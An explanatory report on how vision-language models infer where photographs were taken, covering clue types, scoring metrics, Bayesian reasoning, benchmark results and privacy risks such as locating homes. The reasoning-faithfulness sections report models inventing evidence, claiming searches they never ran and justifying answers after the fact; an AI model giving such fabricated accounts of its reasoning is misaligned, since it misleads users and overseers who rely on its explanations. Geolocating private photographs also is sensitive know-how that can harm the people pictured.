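# How vision-language models infer where a photograph was taken, and how people react

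## What image geolocation is and how a guess is scored

Image geolocation means using what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken. Journalists and investigators do it by hand to check pictures, players of the online game GeoGuessr do it for fun, and computer scientists have been building systems for it since 2008. General-purpose chatbots that accept pictures can now do it too, for anyone who uploads a photo and asks.

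A holiday photograph shows two people from Leeds at a café table on the old harbour of Chania, in Crete. Behind them are ochre and pink house fronts and a shop whose Greek sign includes a phone number beginning 28210. A stone lighthouse is visible at the edge of the frame. The phone that took the picture saved the date and GPS coordinates in the image file as metadata (usually in a format called EXIF), but one of the two people removed the metadata before sharing the picture. If a system receives this file and answers "Chania", it could have reached that answer in four ways.

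### Four routes to a location

Metadata is the most direct way to find where a photograph was taken. Anyone with the original file can read the coordinates with no skill and very little error. Removing the metadata from a copy hides the coordinates only from people who have just that copy. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024) point out in *Image-Based Geolocation Using Large Vision-Language Models* that Facebook and Instagram strip EXIF data from uploaded photos but keep it in a separate database.

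Account and network data locate the user rather than the camera. An IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, usually reveals the user's rough location. A profile may list a home town, and an earlier message may mention the trip. If the couple upload their picture after flying home, the IP address points to Leeds.

A photograph's location can also be found by matching it to a captioned image of the same place online. *GeoSearch* (2026) builds a geolocation system around reverse image search. The method depends on somebody having posted a similar view, which is likely for a famous harbour but not for a side street. Reverse image search can also make guesses worse. In *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) let OpenAI's GPT-4o revise its guesses about Street View images after seeing the top ten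 results from Google Lens. The mean error rose from 793 km to 1,470 km, and the share of guesses in the correct country fell from 80% to 4%. The researchers suspect that irrelevant search results outweighed the model's own, better guess.

The remaining evidence is the visible content, such as the lighthouse, the sign and the house fronts. Only inferring a location from visible content is image geolocation proper, and the rest of this report is about that.

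The line between matching and reading the visible content is not always clear, because a model may have memorised the same photograph in training. Researchers try to rule this out. Jay and colleagues, for example, placed the virtual camera at random spots near 1,563 cities, pointed it in a random direction, and estimated that the chance a model had already been trained on a particular view was close to zero. A model that recognises a harbour because it was trained on many other pictures of it still counts as using what the photograph shows.

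### From matching photographs to asking a chatbot

In *IM2GPS*, Hays and Efros (2008) proposed locating a photograph anywhere on earth purely by finding others that look like it. They collected 6,472,304 Flickr photos tagged with both GPS coordinates and a place name. Their program reduced each photo to a set of measurements, such as a 16-by-16-pixel thumbnail, the mix of colours, the textures, and the lengths and angles of straight lines. Given a new photo, it found the closest match in the collection and returned the match's coordinates.

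*Large-Scale Image Geolocalization* (Hays and Efros, 2015) reports that the program placed 16% of 237 test photos within 200 km of their true locations. With a collection of only 90 photos, it did no better than a random pick, so its accuracy depended mostly on the size of the collection. The program did not recognize what a photo showed. It matched the Sydney Opera House with a hotel in Mississippi and a bridge in London, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon System Estimates Geographic Location of Photos* (2008).

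Matching gets slower as the collection grows, and it can only return places that somebody has photographed. In *PlaNet*, Weyand, Kostrikov and Philbin (2016) instead sorted photos into map cells. They divided the earth's surface into 26,263 cells, smaller where people take more photos, and trained a neural network on 91 million photos to pick the right cell. The network gives every cell a probability, so its output can show that a photo's location is uncertain. For one picture of a fjord, its highest probabilities were in Norway and New Zealand. It placed 37.6% of the IM2GPS test photos within 200 km of their true location, compared with 32.1% for an improved version of IM2GPS.

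Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023), in *PIGEON*, kept the cells but drew them along administrative borders, reasoning that road markings and street signs change there. They started from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images, and trained it further on 400,000 Street View images from 100,000 places in GeoGuessr, a game in which players see a Street View scene and mark its location on a map. PIGEON won all six games against one of the world's best professional players. But it received four images covering the full circle around the camera, which a holiday photo doesn't provide. When Haas and colleagues limited a simpler version of the system to a single image, its median error rose from 61 km to 131 km.

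All of these systems were built only to locate photographs. Later, general models proved able to do this without special training, and *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that some of them, such as GPT-4V, have at times beaten the specialised systems. Jay and colleagues simply told ordinary commercial models to act as competitive GeoGuessr players, and the best of those available in early 2025 had median errors below 300 km.

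These general models are vision-language models (VLMs), which take pictures and text as input and answer in text. A VLM has two main parts. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers that represent what is in it. A language model, the kind of system behind text chatbots, uses those numbers and the user's words to produce an answer one word fragment at a time. *G3* (2024) describes an open VLM called LLaVA, which joins CLIP's image encoder to a language model called Vicuna. The design has no parts specific to geography, such as map cells or a collection of reference photos to search. Anything the model has learned about Greek phone codes comes from the same general training as the rest of its knowledge, and it gives coordinates as text. Many VLMs also write out steps before or with the answer (their reasoning text), which a network like PlaNet cannot do.

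### Landmarks, visible text and scene cues

A location clue is anything visible in a photograph that makes some places more likely than others. Clues can be sorted into three classes.

A landmark is a particular building, monument or natural feature that a viewer can recognise, such as the lighthouse at Chania. It can show where a photograph was taken to within a short walk, provided there is no copy elsewhere. Weyand and colleagues give the example of the Rialto Bridge, which stands in Venice but has a replica in Las Vegas.

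Visible text is writing in the picture, such as road names, shop signs, phone codes and number plates. How precisely it identifies the location varies widely. Greek letters on a shop front point mainly to Greece and Cyprus, while the phone code 28210 points to the area around Chania. If the town is known, a legible road name may narrow the location to a few hundred metres.

A scene cue is a general feature that varies by region, such as vegetation, building style, road markings or light. The ochre house fronts suggest the Mediterranean but don't narrow the location much further. A single scene cue is weak evidence because distant places can look alike. Wei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) remark in *X Marks the Spot* that a pine forest in Canada looks like one in Siberia. Still, Hays and Efros observe that recognising a picture as a tropical seaside, without knowing which one, rules out more than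 99.9% of the earth's surface. They also found that only about half of their successful guesses came from recognising the exact place, while the rest came from general resemblance.

Researchers often divide clues into more categories. Jay and colleagues used 12, most of which fit into these three classes. Their "recognizable landmarks" category is the landmark class, "language" and the lettering on signs are visible text, and roads, architecture, plants, climate and shadows are scene cues. A few things fit two classes. The characters on a number plate are text, but its colour is a scene cue that works even when the plate is too blurred to read.

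### Measuring the error

Most tests ask for a latitude and a longitude and compute the distance error: how far the named place lies from the true one, along the surface of the earth. For two points with latitudes φ₁ and φ₂, where Δφ and Δλ are the differences in latitude and longitude and r is the earth's radius (6,371 km), the usual formula is

d = 2r · arcsin √( sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²(Δλ/2) )

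To summarize the distances for many photographs, researchers report the mean error, the median error (the middle value when the errors are sorted by size) or the accuracy within a distance, which is the share of photographs placed within a stated radius of the true location. Haas and colleagues use the five customary radii: 1 km for "street", 25 km for "city", 200 km for "region", 750 km for "country" and 2,500 km for "continent".

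The names suggest more precision than the distances require. A circle with a radius of 1 km covers about three square kilometres, which in Chania would include the whole old town. Some tests therefore also check whether the model named the right country or city. This measures accuracy at a chosen granularity (how precise the named location is, from country down to street address).

All of these figures also depend on which photographs are used. PlaNet placed 8.4% of the IM2GPS test photos within 1 km, but Hays and Efros had removed the photos that were hopeless to locate from that set. On 2.3 million almost unfiltered Flickr photos, the same network placed 3.6% within 1 km.

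The other common measure is the GeoGuessr score. The company does not publish its rule, so Haas and colleagues worked it out by recording results from the game. For the world map, with d in kilometres, they arrived at approximately

score = 5000 × exp(−d / 1492.7)

A perfect guess earns 5,000 points, and the score halves with every further 1,035 km or so. Here is what that means for the photo from Chania:

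| Distance error | A guess about that far off | Score (about) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | a street behind the harbour | 4,998 |
| 5 km | a suburb of Chania | 4,983 |
| 200 km | the island of Paros | 4,373 |
| 2,000 km | Barcelona | 1,309 |

A guess on the wrong island still gets 87% of the points. Close to the true location, the score drops by only about 3.3 points per kilometre, so guesses in the street behind the harbour and in the suburb differ by 15 points out of 5,000. This scoring is reasonable for a game where players often have to tell one continent from another. It is a poor measure of how much a guess helps someone find the café, because a person can search a few streets on foot but not a whole city. *Not Where You Think* (2026), which is about protecting photographs from geolocation, makes the general point that privacy risk is not linear in distance.

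In published results, a system's average score can be a poor guide to how often its guesses land close to the right place. PIGEON includes a step that refines a guess within its map cell. When Haas and colleagues removed that step, the share of guesses within 1 km fell from 4.8% to 1.3%, but the average score only fell from 4,531 to 4,522. Wei and colleagues report three versions of their own system. The version with the highest score (4,129) named the right city for 18.4% of photos, while the one with the lowest (4,095) did so for 24.6%.

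Scores are also only comparable when they use the same map and the same constant. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule as 5000 × exp(−10d/D), where D is the diagonal of the smallest latitude–longitude rectangle that contains the map, about 14,917 km for the world. The same error therefore loses more points on a smaller map. *Geolocation with Real Human Gameplay Data* (2025) divides the error by 615 km for a map of China, so a guess that is 200 km off scores about 3,612. For the world, it divides by 1,805 km, which would raise the Barcelona guess from 1,309 points to about 1,651. In the test described on Epoch AI's *GeoBench* page, any guess within 25 metres, or within 0.001% of the map's greatest extent if that is larger, gets full marks.

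Mean and median errors can differ widely. Suppose a model places nine photographs 10 km from their true locations and puts the tenth on the wrong continent, 9,000 km off. The median error is 10 km and the mean is 909 km. Real results are skewed in this way because a model that misreads a scene tends to miss by thousands of kilometres. OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model that Jay and colleagues tested, had a median error of 183 km and a mean of 681 km. *GeoAgent* (2026) reports both figures for this reason. The median better describes the error on a typical photo, while the mean reflects the size of the large misses.

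PIGEON's results show how much the choice of summary measure can matter. Across the same 5,000 guesses, its median error was 44 km, its mean error was 252 km, and its average score was 4,525, which is the score for a single guess 149 km off. Only one guess in 19 was within 1 km.

Mao and colleagues give a model zero points when it declines to answer, about the same as for a guess on the opposite side of the globe. In one set of their tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 4,324 points when it named a place, but only 1,243 when missing answers were included. The lower average alone would suggest that the model can barely tell continents apart.

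## Studies of models' reasoning: how clues lead to a place

A distance error measures how far off a guess was, but not how the model arrived at it. Human experts can explain their steps, so they are a useful place to start. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Use GeoGuessr Champion to Test Geolocation Accuracy in VLMs* describes how Radu Casapu, the GeoGuessr world champion, located a picture of a road. A white house with a red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal. Trees that looked like eucalyptus suggested northern Portugal or Galicia, in north-west Spain. The signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal, so Casapu correctly answered Galicia.

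The inference has five steps:

1. Read the clues (the signposts are flat and wide).
2. Recall where each clue occurs (Spain, but not Portugal).
3. Combine the clues.
4. Choose a place.
5. Choose how precise to be (Galicia, rather than a particular village).

A system can fail at one of these and do the rest well. It may misread a street sign, or read it correctly but fail to identify which towns have a street of that name.

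### Combining the clues

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, shows how clues should combine. For one candidate place against all the others,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of clue 1 × likelihood ratio of clue 2 × …

The prior odds measure how likely the place is before anyone looks at the photograph. A clue's likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the clue if the photograph comes from that place, divided by the probability of seeing it if the photograph comes from somewhere else. A ratio above 1 favours the place, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 means the clue doesn't help. The rule is a standard for judging an inference, not a description of what happens inside a VLM.

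In an example with invented numbers, a photograph shows a street sign that reads "Victoria Road", and 120 towns have a road of that name. If all the towns are equally likely, the odds that the photograph was taken in town A are 1 to 119. The shop signs are in English and the cars drive on the left, which fits town A and 39 of the other 119 towns. The probability of seeing these clues is 1 in town A and 39/119 in the other towns, so their likelihood ratio is 119/39, or about 3. The photograph also shows a bus in the colours of a local company that serves only town A and one of the 39 other towns that still fit, town B. The likelihood ratio of the bus is 1 divided by 1/39, which is 39.

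| Evidence so far | Towns left | Likelihood ratio of the new clue | Odds for town A | Probability of town A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road name | 120 | | 1 to 119 | 0.8% |
| + English signs, driving on the left | 40 | 3.05 | 1 to 39 | 2.5% |
| + Bus colours | 2 | 39 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

A photograph could be from town A or town B, and the clues so far make the two equally likely. If a hill behind the street is three times as likely to appear in a photograph from town A as in one from town B, seeing the hill makes the odds 3 to 1 in favor of town A, a probability of 75%.

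Real clues seldom rule a place out completely. Suppose a bus photographed in town A or B has these colours 90% of the time, and a bus photographed in any of the other 38 towns has them 1% of the time, because the company's buses sometimes go there on day trips. Before considering the hill, the probability is then about 41% each for towns A and B, and the remaining 17% is split among the other 38 towns.

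The road name narrowed the search more than anything else in the picture. If there are 100,000 towns in all, it ruled out 99.88% of them, leaving 120. But however clearly a model reads a common road name, it can't identify the town from the name alone, because the sign fits every town with a road of that name equally well.

A unique landmark can be enough to identify a place, because photographs from elsewhere almost never show anything like it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one holiday photograph in a million comes from the old harbour at Chania, that the harbour's lighthouse appears in a tenth of those, and that something indistinguishable appears in one in a billion photographs from elsewhere. The likelihood ratio is then 100 million, which turns odds of a million to 1 against the harbour into 100 to 1 in its favour. If a popular replica put a lookalike in one in a million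 photographs from elsewhere, the odds would still be 10 to 1 against the harbour.

Multiplying the ratios is only correct if each ratio takes into account the clues before it. Suppose a model has to choose between two equally likely countries, one that drives on the left and one that drives on the right, and that one photograph in ten is mirror-reversed, as selfies sometimes are. If a photograph shows cars on the left, the odds are 9 to 1 in favor of the left-driving country. Suppose it also shows steering wheels on the right-hand side and road arrows that suit traffic on the left. A model that counts these as three separate clues gets odds of 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1, which is a probability of 99.9%. But mirror reversal would flip all three at once, so the wheels and arrows add no information, and the correct probability is still 90%.

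Ordinary clues overlap in the same way. English shop signs, driving on the left and streets named after Queen Victoria tend to occur together, in Britain and in many of its former colonies. Anyone who treats them as independent evidence will be too confident that a photograph was taken in Britain.

After weighing the candidates, a model still has to decide how precise an answer to give. The probability that a photograph was taken in a county is the sum of the probabilities for the places within it. If towns A and B are in the same county, then by the table above the county is nearly certain and each town has about an even chance, so the sensible answer is the county. But tests often don't allow that answer. The prompt in *Recognition through Reasoning* (2025), for example, requires one line that names a country and another that names a city, so a model has to name a city even when its evidence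 only supports a region.

### Famous places and their namesakes

How likely each place was to begin with deserves as much attention as the clues in the photograph. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) showed how three Claude models handled a photograph of a pub called the Stags Head without metadata, image search or other tools. Mythos 5 correctly placed the pub in Cape Town. Two weaker models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, got stuck on a better-known Stags Head in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 answered Wellington. Opus 5's reasoning text became confused, and it answered Melbourne, where neither pub is.

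The name fits both pubs equally well, so its likelihood ratio between them is about 1, and the answer depends on the prior odds and the other clues. If the New Zealand pub appeared far more often in a model's training data, the model will in effect start with odds in that pub's favour. Some preference of this kind is reasonable, since people take more photographs of famous places, but it becomes a mistake when it outweighs details that point elsewhere. Clues such as English signs and driving on the left wouldn't help here, because South Africa, New Zealand and Australia share them.

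Anthropic attributes the stronger models' lead to better vision and more knowledge of the world. Mythos 5 was also much more accurate than the other two across the company's whole set of photographs. But the pub is a single example that the company chose to illustrate its point, so it can't show how often fame misleads a model.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HoloGeo*, measured the pull of misleading landmarks more systematically. Their examples include an Eiffel Tower lookalike in Las Vegas and a Loch Ness Monster statue in Newport, in the United States. They obtained the probabilities that a VLM gives to the true place and to the place that the landmark suggests, first for the whole picture and then with the landmark masked. Their measure of harm is

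log(odds of the true place without the landmark) − log(odds of the true place with it),

where the odds are against the place that the landmark suggests. By Bayes' rule, this is the logarithm of the landmark's likelihood ratio in favour of the wrong place, as the model has judged it. If a model favours Las Vegas over Paris by 3 to 1 without the tower, and Paris over Las Vegas by 10 to 1 with it (invented numbers again), it has treated the tower as 30 to 1 evidence for Paris.

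Zhou and colleagues collected 3,000 pictures that scored high on this measure and a related one. The best existing system identified the right city for 23.6% of them, and their own system, trained to weigh several kinds of evidence, did so for 27.3%. They chose pictures in which the landmark had already misled a model, which partly explains the low accuracy and makes these figures a poor guide to performance on ordinary photographs.

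### How models' reasons compare with experts' reasons

Judging whether a model's reasons are usually good requires many cases, so in *GeoRC*, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) compared models' reasons with those of expert players. Casapu and two players from the top 0.01% on GeoGuessr wrote 800 reasoning chains for 500 Street View scenes. Each chain lists clues, with the places each one suggests, and ends with a conclusion. All three players covered the same 150 scenes and divided the other 350 among themselves.

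The experts' instructions resemble an informal version of Bayes' rule. The experts had to describe each clue so that a non-expert could check it, and say how strong it was. An arid climate is a weak clue, for instance, while concrete roads with single-insulator electricity poles point strongly to the Philippines. The conclusion had to be only as precise as the evidence allowed, whether a city, a country or "any tropical island".

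The researchers then asked nine VLMs to locate each scene and list their evidence. A separate language model gave every point on a VLM's list a score from 0 to 100 for how well it matched any point on the expert's list. The average of these scores is the precision. The recall comes from doing the same in the other direction, for every point on the expert's list. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R, and is low if either of them is low:

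F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

To match, two points had to cite the same kind of evidence. Naming the same country earned nothing. The results for some of the participants were:

| Who gave the reasons | Average F1 | Correct country |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, compared with one another | 56.7 | 90–97% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.7 | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4 | 91.2% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3 | 88.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.2 | 90.4% |
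| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (small open model) | 29.1 | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (small open model) | 22.4 | 64.4% |
| Language model that knew the place but had no picture | 18.1 | |

Experts pick different clues from the same scene, so a score of about 57 is a more realistic target than 100. Skill at locating a scene and skill at explaining the location seem only loosely related. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country slightly more often than one of the three experts, yet its reasons scored 13 points below the experts' average. GPT-4.1's reasons scored slightly higher than any other model's, but it got the country wrong more than twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

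The bottom row is the most troubling because it shows that someone who knows the answer can write convincing reasons for it without seeing the picture. A language model given only the country and city made up a list of plausible evidence, and the small open models, which did have the picture, scored only a little higher. On precision alone, the made-up lists (27.9) scored higher than all four of the small open models.

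Talreja and colleagues also read through low-scoring chains for errors. Some chains cited real clues but tied them to too few places. Gemini 2.5 Pro described a white roadside post with an orange reflector as the standard German design and answered Germany for a scene in Czechia, though it added that no specific city could be determined. Other details were invented. For a scene in India, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a distant factory as a sugar plant in Nag Hammadi, Egypt. Models also cited searches on Google Maps or Google Earth, although they had no tools. Some of the evidence was true of nearly everywhere, such as a blue sky with white clouds, which Llama 3.2 described as consistent with the climate of Victoria, Australia.

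The models also missed small details. Experts used the yellow and black stripes on the end of a bridge (Panama), snow poles far down a road (the Nordic countries) and barely visible dashes along a road's edge (Norway). Most of the clues the models cited took up a large part of the picture. The researchers suspect that image encoders lose fine detail, and they tried shrinking two pictures for a model called Gemma 3. In one, a person could still see the power lines at the smaller size. Gemma 3 cited the lines at both sizes, first as typical of rural North America, in support of North Dakota, and then as a significant clue for Kharkiv, in Ukraine. A clue that can support either answer has a likelihood ratio close to 1, even if the model calls it significant.

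The scores also have weaknesses. The judging model wasn't given the pictures, so a true detail that the expert left out could score as badly as an invented one. Its scores correlated at 0.69 with those of human graders, which is decent but far from perfect, and a judge that was given the pictures agreed with the graders less (0.50). The experts sometimes used the in-game compass, which the models didn't have, and quirks of Street View, such as camera quality, that a holiday photograph wouldn't have. Some of the 13-point gap may come from the experts' use of these clues.

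The newest model in the test, Gemini 3 Pro, dates from November 2025, and later systems may well give better explanations. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a system that uses a library of written geographic rules. The system's recall on the GeoRC scenes was 63, close to the experts' 65, while several other systems still gave correct answers for the wrong reasons.

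### How much each clue contributes

GeoRC counts every point on an expert's list equally, though some clues matter far more than others. In *Where on Earth?*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to give each clue a weight. Their benchmark, EarthWhere, has 500 panoramas for which a model must choose among four countries, and 310 harder pictures for which it must mostly give a town, a street or coordinates. The harder pictures come from videos on YouTube and Bilibili, a Chinese video site, in which people explain how they found a place. Volunteers checked the clues those people used and kept 861.

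The simplest measure is the share of a picture's clues that turn up in the model's reasoning text. The weighted version uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing the credit for a joint result. Let v(S) be the quality of the answer that a set of clues S makes possible. For a picture with n clues, the weight of clue i is

wᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

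where the sum runs over every set S of the other clues. In words, a clue's weight is the improvement it brings, averaged over all the orders in which the clues could arrive.

The café sign in Chania can illustrate this, with invented values. Greek letters alone allow an answer of quality 0.3. The phone code alone allows 0.9, and so do the two together, since the code already implies Greece. If the letters come first, they add 0.3 and the code adds 0.6. If the code comes first, it adds 0.9 and the letters add nothing. Averaging the two orders gives 0.75 for the code and 0.15 for the letters. A model that mentions only the letters would get half marks on the simple measure but 0.15 on the weighted one. The method also handles overlapping clues, because a clue gets no credit for repeating what another has already shown. Its weakness is that v(S) is an estimate by another VLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro,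 which judged how good an answer each set of clues would allow.

Models gave slightly better answers when they mentioned more of the valuable clues. Across 16 models and settings, the correlation between the weighted score and the quality of the answer ranged from 0.12 to 0.39. Even at the top of that range, the score accounts for only about 15% of the variation in answer quality. Qian and colleagues found that models often used several clues correctly but missed the decisive one. A model may also have relied on good clues that weren't on the list.

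GPT-5 had the weakest correlations, and the researchers noticed that its visible reasoning was a summary rather than the full text. With web search and its lowest reasoning effort, GPT-5 had an answer score of 82% on the YouTube pictures that called for a place name. The answer score is the share of levels, from country down to street, that a model gets right before its first mistake. But GPT-5 mentioned so few of the clues that its weighted clue score was 0.18. A low clue score can therefore mean that the company shows little of the model's reasoning, rather than that the model overlooked the evidence.

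Without web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer score was 80% on the YouTube pictures, which are mostly from Europe and America, and 26% on the Bilibili pictures, which are mostly from China. Its clue score fell much less, from 0.76 to 0.52. The model may have recognized the clues in the Bilibili pictures but often failed to connect them to a place. The Bilibili pictures may also be harder.

Web search helped only with some pictures. On the country questions, it lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on average, and by 13.2 points for GPT-4o. On the harder pictures that called for a place name, it raised the average score from 72.2 to 76.9 for YouTube and from 21.4 to 22.8 for Bilibili. Qian and colleagues point out that the country pictures contain few details worth looking up. A shop name is usually easier to search for than a type of fence. In one of their examples, GPT-4o used the trees and fencing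 to get the right answer without search, then overlooked them when it had search. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro read the picture correctly but stopped searching before it found the coordinates. Search may also help less with private photographs than these gains suggest, because these pictures come from public videos that reveal the answer, and a search could find the video or a discussion of it.

For *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 500 iPhone photographs in California that were closer to the ones people worry about, many of them in or around private homes. From the home pictures, they gathered 596 cases in which OpenAI's o3, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had named the right metropolitan area, along with the clues the model had listed. Another model, o4-mini, sorted the clues one case at a time, adding a category when nothing fitted and merging categories that overlapped.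 It ended up with 102 categories, and the list stopped changing after case 552.

Regional visual styles and architectural styles ranked high among the ten most common categories of clue, which also included vegetation, lighting, number-plate patterns, street signs, regulatory signs and waste bins. Many of these are hard to keep out of a picture taken in front of a house. Luo and colleagues emphasise that the models used number plates and street signs as readily as trees, and did not appear to treat them as private.

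The ranking shows which clues models mention most, but not which ones help them find the place. It includes only cases the models answered correctly, so a category they mention in every answer, right or wrong, would still rank near the top. Some categories are also barely clues. For example, "regional visual styles" could describe a conclusion as easily as something in the picture.

### Whether the written reasons produced the answer

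Luo and colleagues had three people read the reasoning text of four models, who judged that the text went from visual clues to a location in 98% of cases. It is harder to establish whether those clues led the model to its answer. A reader can check whether a street sign is in the picture and whether the road exists in the town, but neither check shows that the model would have answered differently without the sign.

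Sometimes the order of the text gives a partial answer. Each word that a VLM writes depends only on what came before it, so if the location comes first, the reasons written after it can't have produced it. Talreja and colleagues found this pattern in low-scoring chains, which went straight to a conclusion and then justified it. (A model with hidden reasoning may have considered the same clues earlier, out of the reader's sight.)

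There is also direct evidence that a model can hold information about a photograph's location before it writes anything. In *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026) took the lists of numbers that models compute internally for a picture and fitted a linear formula to predict latitude and longitude from them. R², the share of the variation that the formula explains, reached about 0.8 for landmarks and street scenes in the better models, but was very low for close-ups of objects. When the researchers added a request for coordinates to the input, R² rose as high as 0.88 for landmarks in a model called Qwen2.5-VL. So a model doesn't need to spell out a chain of clues to arrive at a rough location, though the experiment doesn't show that the model uses this information when it answers.

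The written reasoning can still affect the answer. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) inserted one false sentence about the picture, such as the wrong colour for a wall, at the start of the reasoning text of ten open models. They tested each model on questions it had answered correctly without help. On everyday scenes, the models gave the answer that the false sentence implied 46% of the time, even though they still had the picture. This rate ranged from 13% for Gemma 4 to 79% for Kimi-VL. With a neutral sentence in the same position, the models stayed correct 94% of the time. When the researchers replaced the picture with a written description, the models recovered from the false sentence in 86% of cases, compared with 50% when they had the picture.

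None of those questions was about location, and the false sentences came from the researchers, not the models. Still, the result suggests that a detail a model invents could mislead its later reasoning. If it writes early on that a blurred sign is in Cyrillic, it may reason from that sentence and never check the sign again.

Other work on VLMs finds similar gaps between what models see in a picture and how they explain their answers. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) reports that GLM-4.5V, given pairs of pictures with several differences, scored 92.5% for detecting the differences and 58.3% for reasoning that was faithful to the pictures. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) gives examples of correct answers reached through steps that don't match the picture, and of wrong answers that follow accurate descriptions of it. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) finds that the visual details in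 models' reasoning are often irrelevant to the answer and insufficient to support it. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) cites a study in which models rarely mentioned the features of a picture that had biased their answers, though they mentioned hints in the text more readily. If the same is true of geolocation, the general look of a scene could sway a model without appearing among its stated reasons.

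Researchers can test a model's stated reason by changing the clue and seeing whether the answer changes, but the result can be hard to interpret. In *GeoCloak*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a model that placed a shopping street in Columbus, Ohio, citing mainly a Tiffany & Co. shop front. After they edited the shop front out, the model still answered Columbus but cited other clues. The shop front may never have mattered, or it may have mattered but the rest of the picture was enough to identify Columbus without it.

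## Benchmark tests of accuracy

A model can give poor reasons and still name the right place, so researchers also measure accuracy directly. Anthropic's September 2026 test is a good guide to current accuracy. It used 6,000 pictures with precise location tags, sampled by continent from YFCC100M, a public collection of Flickr photographs. The models saw only the picture, with no metadata, reverse image search or other tools.

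| Model | Median error | Placed within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |

The first four are Anthropic's Claude models. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it without the developer's safeguards. Mythos Preview placed half of the photographs within 37 km of where they were taken, often in the right city or just outside it, but fewer than a quarter within 1 km. With 6,000 photographs, the margin of error on these shares is about one percentage point, so the two Mythos models are level on the 1 km measure.

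### Why the two measures rank models differently

Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 have almost the same median error, yet Kimi K3 placed about 400 more photographs within 1 km. This is possible because the median depends only on the middle photograph when they are ranked by error. Suppose one model has errors of 0.5, 0.5, 385, 3,000 and 6,000 km on five photographs, and another has errors of 40, 90, 385, 600 and 900 km. Both medians are 385 km, but the first model placed two photographs within 1 km and the second placed none.

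The two measures probably also depend on different kinds of evidence. To place a photograph within 1 km, a model usually needs a landmark or a readable name that it can tie to one spot. Most photographs have neither, so a low median error requires a model to estimate locations well from vegetation, buildings and road markings. Opus 5's median error is less than half of Kimi K3's, but its share within 1 km is only 1.3 percentage points higher. Mythos Preview's median error is just over a fifth of Opus 5's, while its share within 1 km is higher by about a third. The stronger models seem to improve mostly on photographs that weaker models place in the wrong region or country.

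The best measure depends on the use. The median or country accuracy is most relevant to someone who wants to know what country a stranger is in, while the share of guesses within 1 km matters more to someone trying to find the café in Chania.

### Comparisons with people

Anthropic compares its medians with those of GeoGuessr players, which are 151 km for the Champion Division (the top 0.01% of players), 174 km for the Master Division and 1,714 km for the Gold Division. It concludes that the best models are approaching superhuman ability on outdoor photographs.

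The players and the models did different tasks. The players' figures come from 458 GeoGuessr matches in which Haas and colleagues entered their PIGEON system against people. The players could turn and move around in Street View scenes, so they had more evidence for each location than a single photograph provides. But GeoGuessr makes the rounds harder as a match goes on, which made PIGEON's error higher in these matches than on its test set and may have raised the players' errors too.

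The pictures also differ. A Street View car records whatever lies along the road, while people on Flickr mostly photograph what interests them. Haas and colleagues also built PIGEOTTO, a version of PIGEON trained on photographs from Flickr and Wikipedia, and tested it on both kinds of image. It placed 10.4% of one set of Flickr photographs within 1 km, compared with 0.7% of a set of Street View images. The median errors were much closer, at 383 km for the Flickr set and 415 km for the Street View set. So Flickr photographs seem far more likely to be placed within 1 km, at least by a system trained on similar pictures, but their median error is only slightly lower.

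That somewhat supports Anthropic's comparison, which uses medians. But the evidence comes from one older system. A direct test would give expert players the same 6,000 photographs, and Anthropic says it has no human baseline for them.

*GeoGuesser Bench* (November 2026) compares models with experts on the same locations. Mao and colleagues had 23 VLMs play 42 rounds from the 2023 and 2024 GeoGuessr World Cup finals as agents, with tools to turn the camera, zoom and move along the street. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, and the better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770. A single guess would earn the first score if it were 207 km off and the second if it were 70 km off.

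This comparison is also uneven. Taking the better guess in each round produces a higher human score than any one player would reach. The players had one minute and an interactive map, while the agents had up to 40 steps and had to state coordinates without a map. Opus 4.8 ran out of steps before answering in two of the 42 rounds, and each counted as zero. It averaged 4,570 points on the other 40, so those two rounds account for about half of its deficit. When the researchers removed its ability to move along the street, it wasted fewer steps and averaged 4,646.

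The two tests do not contradict each other, since Mao and colleagues did not test the Mythos models. Opus 4.8 is slightly behind the finalists, and Anthropic's results suggest that some models are better than the Opus line at this task.

"Human level" also means very different things in different papers:

| People | What they saw | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Eight volunteers with little or no GeoGuessr experience | One Street View image | Median 3,737 km |
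| GeoGuessr's Gold Division | Street View, free to move | Median 1,714 km |
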